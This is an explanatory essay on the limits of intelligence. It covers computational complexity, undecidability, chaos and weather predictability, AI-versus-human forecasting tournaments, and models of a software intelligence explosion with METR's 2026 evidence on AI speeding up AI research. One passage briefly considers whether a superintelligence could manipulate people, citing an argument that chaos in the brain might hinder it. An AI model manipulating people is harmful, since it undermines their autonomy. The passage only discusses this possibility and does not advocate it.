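Even when a mind has all the information it needs, the computation may take too long. A puzzle might have n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions that the settings must satisfy. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time. Forethought thinks hardware on Earth could improve by 11 orders of magnitude, which would add about 37 switches.

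Finzi and colleagues observed this kind of growth in an experiment. They gave language models the result of running rule 30 for four steps, along with most of the cells in the starting row. The models could learn to account for the possible values of the hidden cells, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number hidden.

The technologist Ramez Naam and others have concluded from such problems that superhuman AI will change little. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

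1. Most tasks that matter belong to classes of problems whose difficulty grows very steeply with size.
2. Anyone can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. So the best possible mind can solve only slightly larger ones than people can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, finds each of these steps doubtful or false. Step 1 relies on results about solving the worst cases exactly, which people rarely need to do. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips, yet researchers have found the exact answer for one problem with 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length.

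Step 3 leaves out differences in speed, software and resources between minds that face the same kind of problem. Generalised versions of chess and Go are extremely hard by the standards of complexity theory, yet programs play both games far better than any person. Small advantages can bring large rewards, contrary to step 4. A delivery company that removes the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes may beat its rivals, because its profit margin is only a few percent. Small advantages also accumulate, contrary to step 5. A chess player who wins 94 percent of individual games will win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

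Gwern's reply defeats the claim that complexity theory rules out superhuman AI. It doesn't show how far above humans AI could get, and Gwern accepts that neither people nor machines can be omnipotent. Some ways around hard problems also involve acting in the world. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency often gets around encryption by stealing keys, tapping cables or planting bugs in hardware. Reasoning alone still lets a mind find better methods, accept approximate answers and exploit the special features of the cases it actually meets.

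Reasoning can also show that a problem is easier than people thought. Many limits in complexity theory are unproven assumptions, like the two that were disproved along with 3SUM. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expected that puzzles like the one with the switches might need different techniques. Later in October, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about a version of that puzzle in which each condition involves at most three switches. Under the hypothesis, the work for n switches must grow at least as fast as b^n, for some fixed b greater than 1. The disproof means that for any such b, even 1.0001, some method takes fewer than b^n steps once n is large enough.

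As Dir.bg notes, this doesn't automatically provide faster methods for practical problems. The disproof is consistent with work that grows as 2^√n, in which case 10,000 switches would still take about 10^30 steps. Whether any method can keep the growth down to a fixed power of n is the P versus NP question, which remains open. For some other problems, such as perfect play in chess generalised to boards of any size, mathematicians have proved that the work must grow exponentially, however intelligent the solver is.

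### Statements that no proof can settle

More time doesn't help with every question. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

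Turing's result implies a version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem. If a computer can list a set of axioms, and those axioms never lead to a false conclusion and can express statements about whether programs stop, then some true statements of this kind have no proof from the axioms. Otherwise, a computer could find out whether any given program stops by searching through all possible proofs, and it would be running the program H that Turing showed cannot exist.

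Finzi and colleagues discuss a related theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the shortest descriptions of strings of bits. Nearly every long string has no description much shorter than itself. But for any set of axioms there is a number L, often no more than a few thousand, such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that any specific string's shortest description is longer than L bits. If such proofs existed for a large enough L, a short program could search for one and print the string it was about. That program would be a description of the string in fewer than L bits, which contradicts the proof.

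These limits apply to every mind whose reasoning a computer could carry out. They don't show how close humans are to the best possible mind, since a question that no one can settle gives no one an advantage. They also affect fewer famous problems than one might fear. One that they do affect is the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets, which can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory if those axioms are consistent. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, but only because it was difficult.

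### How mathematics can go on without end

Gödel's work also shows how mathematics can always be extended. A consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A mathematician who trusts the axioms can add their consistency as a new axiom. The new set proves everything the old one did and more. It can't prove its own consistency either, so the mathematician can repeat the step without ever reaching a final set of axioms.

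Each extension has to be trusted without proof from the earlier axioms. The checking of the Riemann proof is an example. According to the joint statement in ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), two of the proof-checking programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, but those proofs guarantee this only if set theory is free of contradictions. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction, partly because nobody has found one in a century of work.

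Even a fixed set of axioms has infinitely many consequences, so there is always more to prove. Some short statements have extremely long proofs, and no program can calculate, from the length of a provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every proof up to that length, but Turing showed that no computer can decide this for all statements.

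A mind of fixed size can hold only finitely many of these results, so to keep finding new ones forever, it would have to keep growing or forget some. An endless supply of theorems also need not include an endless supply of useful ones. A computer could go on forever proving that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 1 = 3 and so on, and each result would be new without making the computer better at anything else.

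## How much of the world can be predicted at all

Unlike mathematical proofs, most practical decisions depend on events that haven't happened yet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits how accurate even the best possible forecaster can be, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

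Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, because chess rewards fast calculation, but they think few real-world tasks are like it. In many others they expect a high irreducible error, meaning the error that remains even when a forecaster uses the available information perfectly. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion is harder to test, since researchers can't ask much of their subjects. In one evaluation that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, subjects had nothing to lose in some tests, and in others they were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity. Forecasting is a better test because the outcomes eventually become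 known.

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70 percent will score 0.21 on average, and nobody can do better. A forecast of 60 percent will average 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50 percent will get 0.25. Knowing the true probability improves the score by only 0.04 over knowing nothing, so two forecasters can have similar scores even if one understands the situation much better.

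Irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows, because thinking harder adds no information about the outcome (the data processing inequality). So if people and machines that read the same news forecast equally well, both could have reached the limit of what can be predicted from that news, and an AI with better sources could still forecast more accurately.

### Chaos and the horizon of prediction

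Some systems are hard to predict even when everyone knows their laws. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurement grows exponentially:

e(t) = e₀ × exp(λt)

Here e₀ is the error at the start, e(t) is the error after a time t, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest size anyone can tolerate, E. Solving for that time gives the predictability horizon:

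T = (1/λ) × ln(E/e₀)

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision with which the starting state is measured. Suppose errors double every two days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast by about 20 days, because errors take about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold (2^10 is 1,024). Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments or correct mistakes in the model, but couldn't reduce λ, the rate at which errors grow, by reasoning.

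*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives the conventional rule that forecasts stop being meaningful after two or three times 1/λ. If errors double every two days, this limit is six to nine days.

Jeffrey Heninger worked out a simple case for AI Impacts in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. Two balls that start on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart hit the curved surface at slightly different angles. The bounce doubles that difference, so the paths spread apart on the way to the next disk. By then the gap is at least

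(2 × 5 / 2) × d = 5d.

If the starting position is uncertain by the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 5^12 times as large, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Aiming more precisely does not solve this, because in quantum mechanics fixing the position more tightly makes the velocity less certain.

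A player who can aim to within a millimetre can predict the ball's path for about two bounces. Aiming ten million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds only ten more. A superintelligence with excellent equipment could therefore predict several times as many bounces as a person, but the limit is still low. This calculation applies only to a ball that nobody touches.

### Whether the weather has a two-week limit

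The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered in the early 1960s that even a very simple model of the atmosphere can be chaotic. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2023) traces the estimate that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead to a 1966 committee report by Jule Charney and others, though people often credit it to Lorenz. Errors doubled every five days in one computer model of the time and every ten days in another, and didn't grow in a third. The committee settled on a doubling time of five days, which made one-week forecasts look promising, two-week forecasts borderline and one-month forecasts hopeless. A passage from the 1960s, apparently by Lorenz, gives "perhaps three weeks" instead, according to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*. In 2007 Lorenz said the limit might be around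 two weeks.

In 1969, Lorenz made the more radical suggestion that the atmosphere may be less predictable than the formula above implies. Errors grow much faster in small features than in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) notes that errors take days to double in large weather systems but a few minutes in thunderstorms.

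Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows what follows with a simple example. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose a model can forecast seven days ahead, and someone halves the size of the boxes. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of the original seven days. Halving the boxes again adds a quarter, and so on:

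7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

In ordinary chaos, better measurements always extend the forecast, though each extra day takes more effort. In Palmer's example, the forecast can't extend past 14 days even with infinitely small grid boxes. He wrote that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly imply such a limit.

Recent experiments with AI weather models have reopened the question. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly made small adjustments to the starting conditions to bring the forecast closer to the weather that had actually followed. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and they reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent.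 For 61 of these cases, they fitted the adjustments to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

Nobody could have issued this month-long forecast at the time, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find the adjustments. They present the result as proof that such starting conditions exist, and say that finding them in real time remains an open problem. In the 732 cases, they used only the weather from the first 14 days, and the forecasts kept some advantage until about day 30. The advantage after day 14 doesn't necessarily show foresight, because a forecast that is nearly right on day 14 should stay useful for a while afterwards, just as an ordinary forecast issued on day 14 would.

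The adjustments may also compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes instead of correcting errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21 percent at day four, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. In November 2026 they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts about as much (Vonich and Hakim 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*). They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it helped both models, which narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 percent to 10 percent. So some of the adjustments probably do correct measurement errors, but the experiments don't show how much further ahead those alone would let anyone forecast.

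A deeper problem is that these AI models lack the butterfly effect, the process that is supposed to cause the limit. A tiny change to the starting conditions grows very fast in physics-based models but not in AI ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one, using a single starting day in June 2021. These models also struggled to reproduce the fast early growth.

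In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to training data that leave out small and fast changes. They trained a model to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because friction destroys the traces of earlier motion. It stayed accurate for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. They also compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With shorter steps, small errors began to grow much as they do in physics-based models, but the useful forecast shrank from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of that loss may instead come from the one-hour version taking 24 times as many steps, since it can make a new mistake at each one.

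Vonich and Hakim argue that their forecasts followed the real atmosphere for a month, so small disturbances may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. The sceptical reading is that a model without the butterfly effect can't show that the real atmosphere lacks it, and this reading is safer until someone makes such forecasts before the weather happens.

AI has already improved weather forecasting by learning the average effect of small disturbances on large ones, without simulating every gust. Chen and colleagues write that these models can beat the best physics-based forecasts up to ten days ahead while running at least 10,000 times faster. But the room left to improve day-to-day forecasts looks modest. Vonich and Hakim cite one estimate that reducing today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Beyond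 that point, forecasters can still say a lot about averages and probabilities, such as whether July will be warmer than January.

### Predicting how people's lives turn out

People don't obey known equations, so nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for them. The best-known attempt to measure one is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 pieces of information on each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams then predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job.

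The organisers kept some of the answers secret and scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of guessing the average).

A perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complicated machine-learning methods did barely better than a simple model that used four pieces of information a sociologist might have chosen.

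The failure of so many teams is good evidence that the methods of the time couldn't get much more out of these data, but weaker evidence that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The teams could learn from only about 2,100 families, because the organisers held back the outcomes for the rest. If a certain combination of three circumstances changes a child's prospects, and each circumstance independently affects one family in ten, only about two of those families would have all three. No method could reliably learn the pattern from two cases, though one might with far more data. The survey also left out much of what matters in a life, such as a particular teacher or a neighbour who helps with homework. The challenge supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that error is high, but it didn't test their claim that people are already near the limit, because it didn't compare the models with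 human experts.

### People and machines in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test people against AI, and AI has caught up quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the best AI systems, or bots, on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of that size means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22 percent higher than the bots did.

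The next spring, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals answered 99 of these and narrowly beat the ten highest-ranked bots in Metaculus's comparison. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that on questions from May to August their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

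Other comparisons show the same trend. ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101. By July 2026 the organisers thought the two were probably level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This comparison is less direct than the one at Metaculus, however, because the human forecasts date from 2024.

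In the Metaculus Cup, people and machines compete individually on about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reported that people took the top two places in the latest Cup at the time, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. That September, AI systems came first and second. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). With so few questions, luck strongly affects who wins, so the summer team comparison is better evidence of typical skill.

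So far these results don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams. We would expect a tie if both had reached the limit of what can be predicted, but also if AI were improving quickly and had only just caught up.

The next few years should show which of these possibilities is right. The claim of a ceiling near the human level will look right if AI models keep getting much better at other tasks while their lead over professional teams stays within a point or two. It will be wrong if they open up a lead of ten or twenty points and keep it over several hundred geopolitical questions. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't sure how to treat minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.) A lead that disappeared once someone corrected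 the professionals' calibration would be only weak evidence against their claim.

Researchers could also test the claim by averaging the two sides' forecasts, without waiting for one side to win. If the bots used all the available information perfectly, adding the professionals' forecasts could not improve the bots' score on average. If the combined forecast were clearly better than either side's alone, each side must have missed something that the other took into account, and neither could be at the limit.

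Even if AI and professional forecasters always remained equally accurate, a bot could still forecast many thousands of questions in a season, while a team of ten professionals can study only about a hundred.

### Steering what nobody can predict

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that extra intelligence is much less useful where chaos makes prediction impossible, because nobody can use predictions to plan. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people.

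*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that if chaos stopped a superintelligence from achieving its goals, it should stop people too, yet people build cities and fly aircraft in a chaotic atmosphere. They mostly do this without long-range forecasts. A farmer who can't tell which summers will be dry can still dig a reservoir. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players avoid the disks where possible by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them.

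An agent that can keep intervening can also keep a system on course without being able to predict it far ahead. A child can balance a broom on one hand for a minute without knowing which way it would have fallen. If errors double every two days, a system left alone for 20 days ends up about a thousand times further from its intended path than it started. If someone measures it every two days and pushes it back to within the original error, it never strays more than twice that far. The sensitivity that ruins the forecast also means that a small push, made early enough, can have a large effect.

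Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay also pointed out limits to this. Steering works only while the agent keeps making corrections, because a chaotic system soon drifts away once they stop. The agent also has to measure and respond faster than the errors grow. This is easy when balancing a broom but far beyond anyone's ability with a thunderstorm, where errors double within minutes across many cubic kilometres of air.

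Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a footballer tosses a coin to decide which side to aim a penalty at, even a superintelligent goalkeeper has only a 50% chance of guessing the side before the kick. The goalkeeper could still do better than a human by waiting for the kick and moving faster, but that takes eyes and a body as well as thought.

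## Whether a mind can keep improving itself by thought

The closest real case of a mind improving itself by reasoning alone is an AI system that rewrites its own software while its chips stay the same. Even its experiments are mostly computation. To test a new training method, the system trains a small model on data it already has and measures the result. That result follows from the code and the data, much as the results of AlphaZero's games followed from the rules of chess. Better software could help the system use its data far more effectively, but it couldn't provide new information about the world.

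In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software. Good's argument assumed that each machine would design a much better one. Growth models replace that assumption with a number that people can try to estimate.

### Two versions of the same loop

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, define r as the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI has become faster or more capable by an equally useful amount. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the amount of research done each month.

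Suppose r is 1.25 and the first doubling takes a month. Total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74, for each doubling, so each one takes 1.74 times as much work as the last. But the researchers also work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 1.74/2, or 0.87, times as long, which is about 13 percent less time. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 7.7 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the model must reach some limit before then and stop holding.

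If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2^(1/0.8), or 2.38, times as much work as the last. Since 2.38 divided by 2 is 1.19, each takes about 19 percent longer. The fifth doubling takes two months, the ninth takes four, and the forty-first takes 85 years. In this model the mind never stops improving and eventually passes any given level, but too slowly for this to be called an explosion.

Both figures assume that twice as much research effort always produces twice the progress per month, even when the extra effort comes from more researchers working in parallel. In practice they duplicate each other's work and have to share computers. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a second number, p, which is how many times the pace of progress doubles when parallel effort doubles:

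next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The two cases above have p = 1. Davidson and Houlden's median is 0.3, which means that doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 23 percent. This table shows how long 40 doublings, or about 12 orders of magnitude, would take if the first took a month and r stayed constant:

| r | p = 1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 7.7 months | 20 months |
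| 1 | 40 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 450 years | 11 years |

People who debate the intelligence explosion often put too much weight on r = 1, the threshold that determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. With p at 0.3, software improves a trillionfold in 11 years even in the case where progress slows down, which most people would still consider explosive.

### Estimates of r

Davidson had already argued in a 2025 paper with Daniel Eth that r is probably high enough for an explosion. Both that paper and the one with Houlden rely heavily on Epoch AI's data about programs that recognise images, whose training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjust this figure five times:

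| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get bigger machines with easy new discoveries to make | 1.7 |
| Returns will have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

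The median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the two increases, the next two reductions would take r from 1.4 to about 0.6. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is especially uncertain, because it rests on small machine-learning experiments and on studies of how productive people are. The data support the claim that r could easily be above 1 but don't show that it is.

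Davidson and Houlden's forecast depends less on r than one might expect. They start from the moment when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They guess that software progress would immediately become about eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. They also assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress, so eight years of software progress in one year counts as four years of AI progress. Their main result is a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under one year, and the initial speedup alone would be enough for that. They put the probability of more than ten years of progress in one year at about 20 percent.

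In the model, r also falls steadily as software improves, and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 before software has improved by two orders of magnitude. Each doubling then takes longer than the last.

### Whether harder ideas prevent an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth required for an intelligence explosion is implausible, partly because researchers in a field make the easy discoveries first, so each later improvement takes more work than the last. One of his examples comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the research workforce needed to double the number of transistors on a chip has grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s.

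This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a machine twice as good at research will make twice as much progress. But the model above already includes the rising difficulty, since each doubling takes 1.74 times as much work even in the case that explodes. The chip example is in fact on the other side. An 18-fold rise in effort is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so r was roughly 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but the payoff from finding them was so large that a chip industry run entirely by its own chips would have accelerated. (That is only arithmetic, because the industry also needed new factories.)

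Thorstad's argument is stronger if chips are an exception. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software. They expect software to become more like the average field over time, which is why they make the last reduction in their estimate. On their own figures, r could be below 1 in 2030.

### Where software has to stop improving

A fixed set of chips can run only finitely many programs, so software on those chips can't keep improving forever. The same is true of a mind of fixed size and energy. But the number of programs is far too large to be used to work out where improvement must stop. One gigabyte of memory has 8 billion bits, so it can be in 2^8,000,000,000 different states.

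Forethought estimates the distance to the limit by comparing AI with human learning instead. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs about 10^24 FLOPs while it learns.
2. OpenAI would train its future model GPT-6 with about 10^29 FLOPs, if the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 was as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If each of those FLOPs was as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. That leaves five orders of magnitude.
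4. The best possible learner could be another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than a person.
5. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint is 12.

The second step was a projection from March 2025 that now looks too high. GPT-6 models were in use by October 2026, but according to Davidson and Houlden, Epoch AI thought the biggest company could manage only about 10^29 FLOPs by the end of the decade. If the real figure was 10^27, the gap to human learning is three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the midpoint of the total falls from 12 to 10. The first step is just as uncertain, because Carlsmith's range for the brain, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, could move the total by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

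The fourth step is larger and much harder to check. Davidson and Houlden get it by multiplying seven guesses:

| How a learner could improve on a human | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learn from far more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spend all its time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Learn from better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escape the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
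| Combine the best features of different people | 3 to 10 times |
| Use a better learning method | 3 to 30 times |
| Share thoughts directly between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low ends multiply to nearly 4 orders of magnitude and the high ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

The first three rows concern data and account for more than eight of the 14 orders of magnitude at the high end. The largest guess comes from a rule of thumb for language models, which learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable connection. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. The rule may not apply to brains. If it does, a learner needs much more data to benefit, and reasoning alone can supply that data only where a system can generate its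 own practice and check the results, as in chess or mathematics. A mind that thinks about cells or economies would soon need new measurements, so how much it could improve by reasoning alone could be several orders of magnitude smaller than Forethought's total.

There is no precedent for gains of this size either. Davidson and Houlden report that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose about a hundredfold in three years, and that Epoch AI had found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. That record is short, so it is weak evidence against larger gains over a longer time.

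A gain of twelve orders of magnitude in efficiency would not make a mind a trillion times as intelligent. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, guesses that a million times the effective compute, or six orders of magnitude, could provide a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and clearly more capable. The gap in ability between one of those copies and a top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. Nobody has observed such a mind, but if his guess is right, even six of the twelve orders of magnitude that Forethought estimates would take AI well past the best humans.

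### Whether research runs out of computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, a million brilliant researchers could be left waiting for the same machines. Whether they would be depends on the elasticity of substitution between thought and experiments, meaning how easily one can replace the other, just as elasticity determined how far thinking could replace physical work.

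Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between thinking and chips at exactly 1 and give the two equal weight. On the same chips, research output then rises without limit as the square root of the amount of thinking, so 100 times as much thinking produces ten times as much research. If the elasticity were below 1, research output on fixed chips would be capped, and as ideas got harder to find, progress would eventually slow down however many researchers there were.

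In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the first, the input is the computing power available for research, and the elasticity is well above 1, which means computing power is a good substitute for researchers. In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and the elasticity is close to zero.

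The versions disagree because the largest models kept growing. If a company's computing power and its biggest training run both grow a hundredfold, its resources for experiments have either grown a hundredfold or stayed the same, depending on whether they are measured by total computing power or by the number of full-scale experiments it can run. As computing got cheaper, companies bought far more of it per researcher, which suggests that computing and researchers can easily replace each other. But full-scale experiments got more expensive, and companies didn't replace them with more researchers nearly as much.

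So the dispute is mainly about whether small experiments are good enough. If a method that works on a small model nearly always works on a large one, clever researchers can learn a lot from a few chips, and the first version is closer to the truth. The second is closer if many methods fail only at full scale. According to Davidson and Houlden, some AI researchers have said they would progress only 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That suggests they expect to learn a lot from small experiments, though none of them had experienced such a cut.

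Better software also eases the shortage. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing power, the same chips can test twice as many models of that quality. This helps less if researchers always need to experiment on the largest model their chips can train, because each experiment would still use all the chips.

Training also takes time, so a company that spends three months training each new AI model can't produce a new generation every week. Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of training time in a version of their model where developers use part of each software improvement to shorten the next training run. The chance of more than three years' progress in one year hardly changed.

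### What happened at the AI companies in 2026

By late 2026, AI had sped up its own development in at least one company. The clearest account is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

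METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI and thinks the true acceleration on well-specified tasks could be between 1.3 and 3 times. The index could overstate the improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of the conclusion.

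A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger gain in the speed of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much larger. (Ajeya Cotra is a METR researcher who did not work on the report.) Her estimate runs as follows:

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If only software speeds up, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
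2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may be about ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive. This seems to support the estimate, though METR considers it very weak evidence. The second step also uses the elasticity of 1 that Whitfill and Wu's results put in doubt. If experiments are harder to replace than this assumes, the gain in labour would have to be larger.

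Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's finding doesn't show that it will compound. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so the finding doesn't show improvement on fixed chips, and one doubling of the pace is compatible with an r above or below 1. Stronger evidence of compounding would be a pace that kept rising while computing power and staff grew no faster than before. If the pace stays at about twice the old rate while the models get much better at research, harder ideas or scarce experiments are probably offsetting the gains. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

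A small experiment avoids the problem of self-reports. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task where success is easy to measure, and in much of AI research it is harder to measure.

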